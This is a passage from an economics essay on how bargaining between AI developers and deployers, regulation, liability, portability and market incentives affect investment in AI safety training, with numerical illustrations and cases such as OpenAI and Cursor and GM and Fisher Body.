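These results assume that a regulator can measure safety work and punish a shortfall. If it can, the firms could perhaps write the same measurement into a contract and get the same benefit without a law. A public rule would still have advantages if it created tests that nobody would pay to develop alone, or if it spared the developer negotiating the same clause with thousands of deployers. But the regulator would face the same problem as a court in measuring safety work.

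### Why the fee matters

In Tsoy's model, a safety floor on the finished product never reduces anyone's investment, and a floor on the developer never reduces total investment. In the earlier example with ten travel agencies, the safety level is 6 without regulation, so a floor below 6 changes nothing. If the floor is 8, the developer trains as much as before and each agency buys two more points of data. With 100 agencies and a safety level of about 9.7, a floor of 12 makes the developer increase its training from about 93 points to 144, and the agencies buy no data.

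Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly, but the way the developer is paid seems enough to explain it. In Tsoy's model, the developer's fee depends on what a deployer gains after paying for its own data. A developer that leaves more work to deployers makes the deal less valuable to them, so it receives a lower fee. Under a fixed share of revenue, the deployer's costs don't affect what the developer receives.

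One way to check this is to change only the payment in the single-deployer example, so that the developer receives half of what remains after the deployer has paid for its own safety work. Without regulation, the developer then contributes 0.25 and the deployer 0.5, for a total of 0.75.

A floor of 0.7 now changes nothing. If the developer stopped contributing, the deployer would have to spend 0.49 to reach the floor, leaving 0.21 to divide. The developer would get about 0.11, less than the 0.19 it earns by continuing. A floor of 0.9 raises the developer's contribution slightly, from 0.25 to 0.3. The floor no longer backfires, although costs are still quadratic and the deployer still has no competitors.

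The reverse change makes a safety floor backfire in Tsoy's model. Suppose the developer receives half of what 100 agencies save from fewer accidents, and the agencies pay for their own data out of the other half. Without a floor, the developer still trains to 93 points. With a floor of 8, it can stop training entirely because the agencies must make up the difference. It gives up about 39 in revenue but saves 92 in data costs. Safety falls from 9.7 to 8, and the agencies buy 700 points of data in total to replace the developer's 92.

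Real fees probably lie between these cases. A small agency charged a published price per token pays the same rate however much it spends making its chatbot safe. A large customer can ask for a discount because the model needs a lot of extra work. A rule on deployers is therefore more likely to backfire where most of them are small.

Competition between developers would limit the damage, since agencies that must meet a standard can switch to a model that needs less work. Laufer and colleagues mostly analyse one developer and one deployer, and leave competition among multiple developers or deployers to future research.

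Floors on the developer have a different weakness in Tsoy's model. With ten agencies, if the regulator requires 25 points of training from the developer, each agency cuts its own data from 3.5 points to 1 and safety stays at 6. Total spending on data falls from 40.25 to 34, with the agencies gaining 12.5 between them and the developer losing 6.25. To raise safety, the regulator would need to require more than 36 points from the developer or set a floor on the finished product.

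### Harm outside the deal

So far, safety has mattered only because it earns or saves the firms money. Preventing harm to outsiders, such as the relatives who arrive to find no room, does neither unless somebody makes the firms pay for that harm.

Suppose that, in the example with one deployer, each unit of safety also prevents 0.5 of harm to outsiders. The best total is now 1.5 units of safety when outsiders are counted, but a perfect contract between the two firms would still produce only 1.

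Floors of 0.75 on the developer and 1.5 on the finished product would achieve the best total. Each firm would then earn about 0.19, the same as without regulation. Up to this level of harm to outsiders, regulation can benefit both the firms and outsiders. If the harm is greater, the best floors leave the firms worse off than no regulation. When the harm is 1 per unit, the best total is 2 and both firms only break even. Companies that welcome moderate rules as a way to coordinate might therefore oppose stricter rules that fully protect outsiders.

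A regulator can also fine deployers for the harm. In Tsoy's model, the deployer's accident costs include fines as well as lost reputation, so higher fines increase the amount of safety it wants. If fines doubled accident costs for the ten agencies, the safety level would rise from 6 to about 8.5. As long as the agencies still buy some data, the developer's choice depends on the price of that data and not on the cost of accidents, so the agencies would do all the additional training.

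Who receives a subsidy matters too. Halving the agencies' data costs would also raise safety to about 8.5, but the developer would cut its own training from 6.25 points to about 1.6 because that training would save the agencies less money. Halving the developer's data costs would raise its training to 25 points and leave safety at 6. Subsidizing the developer makes sense as a way to reduce wasted spending, and Tsoy suggests that taxes on the firms could pay for part of the subsidy.

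Fines work only if someone can connect an accident to the firm that caused it. The diffuse, delayed or hard-to-trace harms noted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* may never lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Pre-release requirements don't depend on finding a victim, but someone has to know in advance what to test for.

### Who answers for harm in the European Union

Liability could give both firms a reason to consider harm to outsiders, but the law has to divide it along the chain. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

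An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product and, if a defective component caused the defect, against the component's manufacturer as well. Component manufacturers would probably include the developer of a foundation model that a deployer has built into its product. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, so extensive fine-tuning could make a deployer liable in this way. The firms can agree among themselves who bears the final cost, but their contracts cannot remove the injured person's claim.

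The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. A patient whose treatment goes wrong because software left an allergy out of a summary could have a claim. A traveller who loses a deposit after bad advice about cancellation would have to rely on other law, as would her relatives. The directive therefore does little about many of the everyday failures in Tsoy's model.

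Proving that the foundation model was defective, rather than the deployer's instructions or data, will also be difficult. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These powers should help people with serious injuries more than those with small losses, who are unlikely to sue.

The AI Act sets duties that apply whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and tell the businesses that build on them what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate and reduce those risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that these developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but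 that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain.

A business that modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider under the Act, with duties limited to the modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A travel agency that fine-tunes a chatbot on its booking records would use far less. It must make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, but the Act sets no minimum quality for the chatbot's advice on cancellations.

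The requirements are much heavier for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. The company that builds the system must manage its risks, test it and document it. The business that uses it must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it. Reed and colleagues note that professional users in regulated sectors, such as banks, usually have other compliance duties too. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

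The backfiring argument applies to European law most directly in the case of high-risk systems. The safety standard falls mainly on the company that builds the finished system, while a developer whose model poses no systemic risk mostly has to supply information. If the standard is weak and the developer's fee doesn't depend on how much work it leaves to others, the developer could respond by doing less. But Laufer says in his article for Fast Company Middle East that the model behind this argument doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

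## The view that deployers are the ones held up

Deployers also invest in work that is tied to one supplier. A travel agency that builds a booking agent around one model decides which requests to block and tests the result on thousands of conversations. Much of this work loses value if the agency has to change suppliers. An agency that expects its supplier to raise fees, favour the supplier's own competing product or end access will therefore spend less on the guardrails and tests that protect its customers.

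Tsoy's model rules out hold-up of deployers, because they do their safety training after the two sides have settled the fee. Xie reverses the order in a model of platforms that host AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using tools and other software). Both orders can apply to the same two firms. An agency that agreed on a fee before it built its guardrails is protected from hold-up only until the contract comes up for renewal.

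### Building first, paying later

In Xie's model, one platform first decides how much of their work and records deployers may take if they leave, and how reliably others can check those records. A second platform decides how much credit to give deployers that arrive with them. The deployers then invest. After seeing what they have built, the first platform sets its fees, or gets the same result by changing revenue shares or sending a deployer fewer tasks. Finally, each deployer stays, leaves or works with both platforms.

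In the main version, the platform sets its fee as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it need only let a deployer keep what the deployer could earn elsewhere, which is r(p) per unit of investment. Here p runs from 0, where the platform lets no records out, to 1, where it lets out everything that can properly leave, and r rises with p. Even when p is 0, the deployer can fall back on assets such as its general code, its skills and some of its customers.

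Investing e units costs ce²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. The deployer stops when the cost of another unit, ce, reaches what it can keep:

e = r(p)/c

This formula doesn't include what the work earns on the original platform, so a deployer that makes its agent twice as useful there gains nothing unless the agent would also be worth more elsewhere.

Xie separates two causes of underinvestment, and each has its own term in the model. The first term, F′(e) − r(p), comes from later fees and is the difference between what another unit of investment earns directly on the platform and what the deployer can keep. The second, G′(Ne), comes from benefits to other agents, where N is the number of deployers. For example, an agent that finds hotel rooms can only recommend one until a payment agent can complete the booking. If each agent succeeds 80% of the time, customers get their rooms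 64% of the time. Raising the payment agent's success rate to 90% raises that to 72%, but the payment agent's builder may see little of the extra revenue.

Suppose each unit of work on an agency's agent earns 6 directly and 2 through other agents, c is 1, and the agency could keep 2 per unit elsewhere. The agency invests 2 units. It would invest 6 if it could keep all the direct earnings, and 8 would be best for everyone on the platform combined. Fear of later fees explains four of the six missing units, and unrewarded benefits to other agents explain the other two.

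Xie also considers a deployer with some bargaining power. If the two sides split the gains from staying together evenly, Xie's formula gives an investment of 5 in this example. That is probably too high, because the formula calculates the benefit to other agents as if all the deployers raised their investment together. If six deployers share that benefit equally, a deployer that raises its investment alone can bargain over only a sixth of the benefit it adds, so it invests about 4.2.

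### A right to take the work elsewhere

Xie's main remedy is portability, a right for deployers to take their workflow settings, task records and reputation to another platform, along with any user data that the users agree to release. The original platform can still change its fees, but it can take less from a deployer that is able to move.

A platform may offer portability voluntarily. In the example, without portability, the agency's agent is worth 16 and the agency keeps 4, so the platform earns 12. If portability doubles what the agency could keep elsewhere, from 2 to 4 per unit, the agency invests twice as much, the agent is worth 32 and the platform earns 16. At 6 per unit, the platform again earns only 12 because the agency keeps so much of the larger total. The platform would therefore stop at 4 per unit, although the joint gain after the agency's costs rises from 14 at 2 per unit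 to 24 at 4 and 30 at 6.

These figures exclude the cost of portability. Somebody has to export the records and adapt them to another system, the platform loses business to rivals, and records can be false or misleading. Workflow files may also contain private information or credentials for other tools. If this cost the platform more than 4 per deployer, it would not allow any exports.

Portability also depends on the second platform, because a deployer gains nothing from exporting two years of test results if nobody accepts them. Each platform may wait for the other to pay for a common format first. Better checking makes the second platform more likely to accept the records, but it may also lead the original platform to release fewer of them. Once rivals trust the records, leaving becomes more attractive, and the original platform has to let its deployers keep more money.

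In an illustrative numerical example with six deployers, Xie finds that the platform chooses a portability level of 0.42, which is below the level that is best for society. The figures don't describe any real market. A platform may also allow too much portability if it doesn't bear the security risks of moving agents around.

### A promise on fees

The platform could instead promise not to raise its fees or cut the number of tasks it sends. That would protect the deployer's return directly, but it could also prevent the platform from raising fees when computing costs rise or removing an agent that had become unsafe. Portability avoids this problem because the platform promises only that deployers can leave with their records, and it remains free to change its fees and the number of tasks it sends.

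Xie shows that the cheapest protection may combine a promise with portability, because each additional unit of protection from either one costs more than the last. Suppose the platform wants to raise the return the agency can count on by 2 per unit. A promise that protects x of this costs x², and portability that protects y costs 3y². The promise alone would cost 4 and portability alone would cost 12, but a promise covering 1.5 combined with portability covering 0.5 would cost 3.

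Neither remedy by itself pays deployers for helping other agents. The platform could add a payment (2 per unit in the example) or an equivalent discount, but it would first have to measure how much one agent contributes to the success of others. Xie suggests that platforms measure this by randomly varying which agents receive tasks.

### What carries over to safety

The model treats investment in capability generally. This includes testing, permission limits and the handling of unusual cases, which can make an agent safer, but also anything else that makes an agent more useful. The model doesn't include accidents or harm to outsiders. A deployer that invests less might even cause less damage, if its agent can do less as a result.

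The argument applies to safety work that is worth more with one supplier than with others. A collection of awkward refund requests with the correct answers is useful with any model, so the agency risks little by building one. It risks more by tuning a filter to one model's typical mistakes or collecting six months of test results on that model, because both are worth less with another supplier. Xie points out that a task record can go out of date when the underlying model changes. Portability is probably a weaker remedy for safety evidence than for workflow settings, because a new supplier's model will fail in different ways and the agency will have to repeat most of the tests whatever its legal rights.

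Safety can suffer more directly, though, when deployers are held up than when the developer is. In the earlier example, the ten travel agencies made up for the developer's shortfall and still reached a safety level of 6. If each agency instead expected a later fee rise to take half of what its safety work saves by preventing accidents, it would aim for a level of about 4.2. The agencies are the last firms in the chain, so nobody would fill the gap unless the developer trained much more.

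### OpenAI and Cursor

A 2026 dispute over Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies, showed how quickly a deployer's access to a model can become uncertain. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX agreed in June to buy it for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so the purchase put a developer and a deployer under one owner and left OpenAI supplying a competitor. In July, Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit released Grok 4.5, which Cursor offered on every plan, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

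The purchase closed on 14 August. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract, and explained why in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. A change-of-control clause in the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel if Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI proposed to shut off access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the models it had but get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

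OpenAI wrote that it "cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms". It cited Musk's other companies, saying that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after he bought it and that he had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used them. It didn't accuse Cursor of breaking any rule.

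OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build that week, and the product now offers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. The agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, which matters to OpenAI because a competitor could train its own model on those outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News (2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

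### Whether Cursor could simply have switched

The threat would have done Cursor little harm, because Cursor estimated that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its traffic. Beam AI, a software vendor, credits this to Cursor's decision to use several suppliers, and argues that the same announcement would have threatened the whole company if OpenAI had handled 60% of the traffic. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside the editor by paying OpenAI directly through their own accounts.

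This is a good objection to any claim that OpenAI had Cursor trapped, but it has limits. Cursor had an interest in making the share sound small. Some of its business customers could also have relied on OpenAI for nearly everything, even if the average was 5%. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, pointed out that several of the editor's most convenient features need model access that runs through Cursor, so programmers could not have kept those features by using their own accounts.

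Cursor is also an unusual deployer. It had about $2.6 billion in annualised revenue, and a choice of models was part of what it sold. A travel agency with one chatbot would have to write and test guardrails separately for each model it wanted to keep in reserve. If doing this adequately costs 20 per model and the agency can spend 40, it can test one model thoroughly or two adequately. Testing two protects the agency against its supplier but may leave customers with a less thoroughly tested chatbot.

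So the ability to switch doesn't rule out the underinvestment that Xie describes, and may partly result from it. A deployer that worries about hold-up by its supplier can avoid building anything that works with only one model. It will then look safe from hold-up, and outsiders won't know about the guardrails it decided not to build.

European law would not have helped Cursor much. Constantin notes that the EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

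### Hold-up, rivalry or enforcement

Anthropic gave another coding tool, Windsurf, much less warning. In June 2025 it cut off Windsurf's access to its Claude models with under five days' notice, according to Beam AI. News reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. This was rivalry rather than hold-up, because Anthropic didn't want to supply a company that its main competitor might soon own and wasn't trying to get a higher fee out of Windsurf.

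The Cursor case is harder to classify. Hold-up normally ends in a deal, because the threat to leave is a way of getting better terms. This dispute did end in a deal, after OpenAI gave notice and let its own deadline pass, and OpenAI obtained protections it wanted. But those protections concern the use of its models, and without the financial terms, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also took a larger share of what Cursor earns. OpenAI was also using a right that Cursor had accepted in the contract, and SpaceX could have allowed for that right when it agreed on a price.

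Some analysts saw the withdrawal mainly as a competitive move. OpenAI sells its own coding agent, Codex, and the market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision strengthened Codex and made access to models a competitive tool. Musk and OpenAI had also spent much of the year in court. But if OpenAI had mainly wanted to weaken Cursor, it would have had little reason to give Cursor access to Astra less than three weeks after the original deadline.

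OpenAI's stated reason fits the outcome better. It had said it didn't trust the new owner to follow its terms, and it restored access once it had stronger terms. It is most likely that OpenAI was enforcing its terms against a competitor it distrusted, and that the change of ownership gave it the leverage to renegotiate. If so, the case is at most weak evidence of hold-up. It is no evidence about safety spending, since none of the reports say that Cursor or its customers had cut back on tests or guardrails because they feared losing access.

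A supplier can also destroy a deployer's investment without wanting anything from the deployer. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI told users of Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, that it would shut the product down on 30 November, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. It offered instructions for moving to two of its other products. OpenAI's decision to end self-serve fine-tuning creates a similar problem for deployers that have trained their own versions of its models.

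A supplier's motive for cutting off access makes little difference to a travel agency deciding how much to spend on guardrails. If the agency thinks there is a one-in-five chance of losing access before it recoups the spending, it will discount the return by about a fifth, whether the cause is a fee dispute, a takeover or a discontinued product. The motive matters more for choosing a remedy. A promise not to raise fees would not have helped Windsurf, but a longer notice period would have given it time to test its product on another model. Windsurf had less than five days' notice, while Cursor had 76 days and the users of Agent Builder had 180.

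## The view that markets already reward safety training

Sceptics think developers already have good commercial reasons to make their models safe. A developer sells the same model to thousands of businesses and builds its own products on it. It deals with its largest customers year after year, and it loses sales if its models become known for causing trouble. On this view, developers invest in safety training even if deployers keep part of the gain.

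Much safety training also makes a model more useful. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that states the cancellation terms correctly and admits when it doesn't know them, whether the developer calls that training safety or quality work. The sceptics' argument is strongest for everyday behaviours like these, which are also the ones Tsoy models.

### The developer's own products

In Tsoy's model, the developer earns money only from access fees. Real developers also sell chatbots and coding tools directly, with no deployer in between to keep part of the gain.

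The earlier illustration, in which safety spending of s adds 20√s of value, shows roughly how much this could matter. With an even split, the developer spent 25 when the best amount was 100. Suppose instead that half of the value comes from the developer's own products, where it keeps all of the value, and half comes from deployers, who still split it evenly with the developer. The developer then spends about 56, and the net gain is about 94 out of a possible 100.

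Those figures overstate the developer's gain from safety training, because the developer rarely captures the full benefit. A subscriber on a fixed monthly price doesn't pay more when the chatbot gets safer, so the developer gains only if safety attracts subscribers or keeps them from leaving.

AI companies differ in how much of their revenue comes from businesses. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports from investor documents that OpenAI expects businesses to supply around 40% of its revenue by 2030. Anthropic already gets a substantial majority of its revenue from businesses, but not all of that revenue is exposed to bargaining with deployers, because some comes from Anthropic's own products, such as the coding tool Claude Code.

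Selling directly to users also exposes a developer to the cost of accidents, because there is no downstream business, such as a travel agency, to take the blame. Gertz and Kilcrease note that courts are already hearing cases about people who talked intensively with chatbots before committing suicide or murder.

In Tsoy's model, the developer's proportional shortfall doesn't depend on how many deployers it has, so having many customers helps less than it might seem.

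### When it pays to keep a promise

Two firms that expect to trade again can sometimes sustain a bargain that no court would enforce. Let G be what a firm gains today by breaking its promise, and L what it loses in each later year because its partner no longer trusts it. Let d be the value today of a dollar due next year, reduced further for the chance that the relationship ends for some other reason. The later losses add up to dL + d²L + d³L and so on, so cheating pays only if

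G > dL/(1 − d)

In the illustration, both firms did better if the deployer paid an extra 40 and the developer spent 100 on training instead of 25. If the deployer promises to pay the 40 once the training is finished and then refuses, it is 40 better off this year. But the developer goes back to spending 25, and from then on the deployer earns 50 a year instead of 60. At d = 0.9 the lost 10 a year is worth 90 today, so the deployer should pay. Refusing is worthwhile only if d is below 0.8.

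If the deployer pays in advance, the developer is the one tempted to break the agreement. If it takes the money and spends only 25, it gains 25 this year but then earns 25 a year instead of 40. The developer does better by keeping its promise as long as d is above about 0.63, so in this example paying first makes the bargain easier to sustain, provided the deployer can tell what it got.

Conditions in AI seem fairly good for promises of this kind because developers release new models every few months, so a customer that feels cheated or a developer that a large customer has squeezed can soon respond. But customers also change models for reasons unrelated to trust. If there is a one-in-three chance each year that the agency moves to a rival because the rival's model is better, d falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and neither promise holds. Easy switching therefore makes each relationship less valuable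 to protect, even though sceptics count on it to punish unsafe developers.

Small agencies that pay published prices benefit only if large customers obtain better training for a model that everyone shares.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

Economists disagree about whether repeated dealing was enough to prevent hold-up in its most famous example, the relationship between General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 GM bought 60% of Fisher's shares and agreed to buy closed bodies from it for ten years at Fisher's variable costs plus 17.6%. The Fisher brothers kept control of the company under a voting agreement that lasted until 1924. GM bought the remaining 40% in 1926.

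Klein, Crawford and Alchian's 1978 paper on hold-up argued that the long contract protected Fisher's investment in plants suited to GM's cars but left GM dependent on Fisher. When demand for closed cars surged, they wrote, Fisher refused to put its plants near GM's. Klein later added that Fisher kept using labour-intensive methods because every extra dollar of wages or shipping earned it another 17.6 cents. According to *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics* (Langlois, 2018), the example spread across the field until at least five papers criticised it in 2000.

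Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, concluded from the records that no hold-up had occurred. Fisher built its new body plants in 1922 and 1923 close to GM's assembly plants, in places such as Pontiac, St. Louis and Buffalo. GM paid for the one at Tarrytown, New York, and probably for many others. By 1924 three of the Fisher brothers sat on GM's board and its executive committee, and Coase thought it ludicrous that GM would keep promoting men who were cheating it. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, also found that the companies trusted each other, and denied that Fisher's production methods were specific to GM. They argued that GM merged with Fisher to coordinate production, secure its supply of bodies and use the brothers' talents as executives.

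Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, accepted that the contract had worked well until 1924. By his count, 12 of the 14 assembly plants that Fisher added in those years were near GM production. But GM's output rose 42% in 1925 and 48% in 1926, and Fisher refused to move Buick body production from Detroit to Flint, 57 miles away, where GM assembled the cars. Alfred Sloan, GM's president, later testified that buying the rest of Fisher "was a must". Klein argued that Fisher was holding out for a large payment and got it in the price GM paid for the shares.

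The dispute is therefore largely about one plant, in Flint. Coase has the stronger argument about plant locations, and nobody has produced comparable records of deliberate inefficiency. On Flint, Klein has Sloan's testimony, but Fisher had an ordinary reason to stay in Detroit, where it also made bodies for Chrysler. Klein grants that a new plant would have left Fisher exposed to GM when the contract ran out in 1929. If that risk stopped Fisher from building, the fear of hold-up still delayed a useful investment, even if nobody extorted anything.

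Goldberg (2008), in *Lawyers asleep at the wheel?*, supported the sceptics by arguing that the 1919 contract was never legally enforceable, because Fisher hadn't really promised anything in return. If so, something other than the courts kept the two companies cooperating for five years. Coase's explanation is that firms usually stay honest because they need future business. He also pointed to A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames with equipment built largely for GM and worked well with GM for decades without a merger.

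These cases don't show how common hold-up is. Economists chose Fisher Body because it looked dramatic, and A. O. Smith is only one counterexample. The dispute does suggest that hold-up is rarer, or at least harder to identify, than its prominence in textbooks implies. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) also allows that a hold-up may waste little even when it happens. But a lack of visible conflict is weak evidence that developers invest enough in safety training, since a developer that expects hold-up can avoid conflict by investing less.

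Klein's explanation for the breakdown could worry AI companies more than the hold-up story. He thinks a contract holds only within a certain range of conditions, and that GM's unexpected growth pushed its contract outside that range. AI companies grow far faster than GM did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, treats a 45% rise in Anthropic's revenue over three months as disappointing. In the formula, though, growth raises the value of future trade as well as the gain from cheating today. GM was also stuck with a ten-year pricing formula that had four years to run, while AI companies can avoid much of this danger by signing shorter contracts.

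### Partners that share the work

Developers also depend on cloud companies, and competition authorities have worried about the investments and supply deals between them. The economic defence of these partnerships is that they divide the work efficiently. Cloud companies supply their plentiful money and computing, and developers supply research skill. Most developers work with several cloud companies, so no single partner can easily shut them out, and large orders lower the cost of computing for everyone involved.

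Anthropic has three large suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus lists multi-year commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. This puts it in a better position than a developer that relies on a single supplier, although such large commitments also make it harder to leave a supplier.

The argument is a good answer to the suspicion that every close partnership involves a hidden abuse of power, but it is less relevant to safety training. Even if a cloud company can't exploit a developer, the developer may still face travel agencies that keep half the gain. A partnership can also be efficient at producing capable models even if no one in it wants to pay to make rare accidents less likely.

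### Which customers want safety

How much the market rewards safety depends on who the customers are. Gertz and Kilcrease distinguish businesses, consumers, governments and the developer's own internal use. They base their conclusions on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews with companies, investors, officials and researchers. The conclusions therefore reflect how people in the industry expect customers to behave rather than what customers have paid for.

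On this view, established businesses will be cautious buyers. A hospital or a power company must satisfy regulators and protect its reputation, and its security staff will look closely at anything that behaves oddly. If such businesses become the most profitable customers, developers could compete to prove that their models are reliable. Gertz and Kilcrease cite Census Bureau surveys in which only 18% of US businesses were using AI for any business function, and they think legal and security teams are partly responsible for the slow uptake. A sceptic of the underinvestment argument would say that a developer who can reassure these reluctant businesses stands to gain many customers.

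But many buyers can't tell which model is safer. Developers publish model cards, documents that describe a model and its test results, but these follow no common format and are written mainly for technical readers. Outside evaluations are also written for researchers. Gertz and Kilcrease conclude that a business may buy something riskier than it wanted, or buy nothing. In either case, a developer that spends more on safety doesn't get the sale.

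Some large insurers have started to exclude AI from general liability policies because they can't quantify the risk. That should make businesses want safer models, since they now bear more of the cost of accidents. But it also deprives buyers of a simple measure of safety, because they could have compared what insurers charged to cover different models.

Consumers may worry about their own data, but Gertz and Kilcrease doubt that they will pay to reduce risks to society at large. Governments are more likely than other customers to care about catastrophes, and can write safety requirements into their purchasing contracts. But they can also press developers to relax guardrails, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military and law enforcement uses, so a large customer may be willing to pay for fewer restrictions than the developer wants to impose.

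Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 may indicate what customers respond to. Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to customers' disappointment with some of Anthropic's models and to OpenAI's strong Astra model, and also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model. This is one commentator's reading of a single quarter, but customers do notice weaker performance and data retention, and both affect them directly.

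### What developers spend

Spending figures would help test the sceptics' view, but developers' public commitments are hard to turn into amounts of safety training. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, the amount pledged would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the company bought more computers.

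Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, commits it, as a public benefit corporation, to balancing its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board. These arrangements allow Anthropic to spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, but they don't set an amount.

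Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, perhaps to look like a normal company to investors. He also puts its cash at $131 billion, so lack of money can't explain any shortfall in its safety training. He thinks Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will carry out the rest of its "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry joins in. This suggests that Anthropic fears losing ground to rivals, which is a different problem from deployers keeping part of the gain.

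Outsiders have tried indirect measures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses the volume of companies' publications, though its author admits that this has a doubtful connection to what matters. A company can train its models carefully and publish little about it. Computing budgets are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a small share of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest presumably goes on experiments, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful.

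A precise spending figure still wouldn't settle the question, since low spending could also mean that customers place little value on safety. A better test would be whether developers win contracts or charge more after a safety improvement that customers can verify.

### Safety that customers cannot see

The main reply to the sceptics is that customers reward only the safety that they can see and that affects them. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A travel agency that handles 100,000 conversations a year has about a one-in-ten chance of meeting the problem that year, and could easily dismiss it as bad luck. Across a billion conversations a year among all the model's users, there will be about a thousand such failures. The developer may well notice the pattern, but most customers will never see a failure, so they are unlikely to leave because of one.

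Slow discovery also weakens repeated dealing. In the earlier example, the developer takes 40 in advance and then skimps on training, with d at 0.8. If the agency finds out within the year, the developer gains 25 and loses future profits worth 60, so skimping leaves it worse off. If the agency takes three years to find out, the developer gains about 61 and loses only about 38, and if the agency never finds out, the developer loses nothing.

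Customers can learn of a failure through a developer's reputation sooner than they would discover it themselves. One widely reported failure might hurt a developer more than thousands of unreported ones, so developers have a strong reason to prevent accidents that journalists can easily understand. They have less reason to prevent failures that nobody traces back to the model, or harm to outsiders that the deployer never pays for. Better public tests would help with the failures that buyers would care about if they knew of them.

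The sceptics' argument doesn't cover models that a developer keeps for itself. Gertz and Kilcrease worry that a company may see less need for guardrails on a model it never intends to release, even though the model could leak or cause harm inside the company. Hold-up can't explain underinvestment in safety training in that case, because no deployer takes a share of the gain, but there is also no customer to reward the developer for doing more of it.

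## Is safety training useful to every customer, and does it survive fine-tuning?

The printing press in Klein, Crawford and Alchian's example was worth much less to anyone but the publisher, so the publisher could force worse terms on its owner. Safety training looks less vulnerable to this, because a travel agency, a bank and a hospital all want a model that refuses dangerous requests. Whether this protects the developer depends on what it could earn from the training if one customer left, and on how much of the training remains after customers fine-tune the model.

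### What the training is worth elsewhere

In the earlier illustration, safety spending of s adds 20√s of value for one deployer. Suppose that if the two sides fail to agree, the developer can still get a fraction λ of that value from other customers. (This λ is unrelated to the data costs in Tsoy's model.) The two sides then bargain only over the remaining 1 − λ. If they split that evenly, the developer's share of the whole value is

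λ + (1 − λ)/2 = (1 + λ)/2

A developer with a share φ spends 100φ². If λ is 0, it spends 25 and the net gain is 75. If λ is ½, it spends 56.25 and the net gain is 93.75. If λ is 1, it spends 100, the jointly best amount, and the net gain is 100. An alternative only half as good (λ = ½) therefore cuts the loss by three quarters, from 25 to 6.25.

That may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that any alternative improves the developer's terms. In the kind of bargaining Inderst and Wey describe, an alternative matters only if it beats what the party would get anyway. A developer that could get 40% of the value elsewhere and expects 50% here can't credibly threaten to leave, so it still spends 25. If it could get 80% elsewhere (λ = 0.8), the threat is credible, but it gets only 80% here and spends 64, compared with 81 under the formula.

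### From general refusals to custom work

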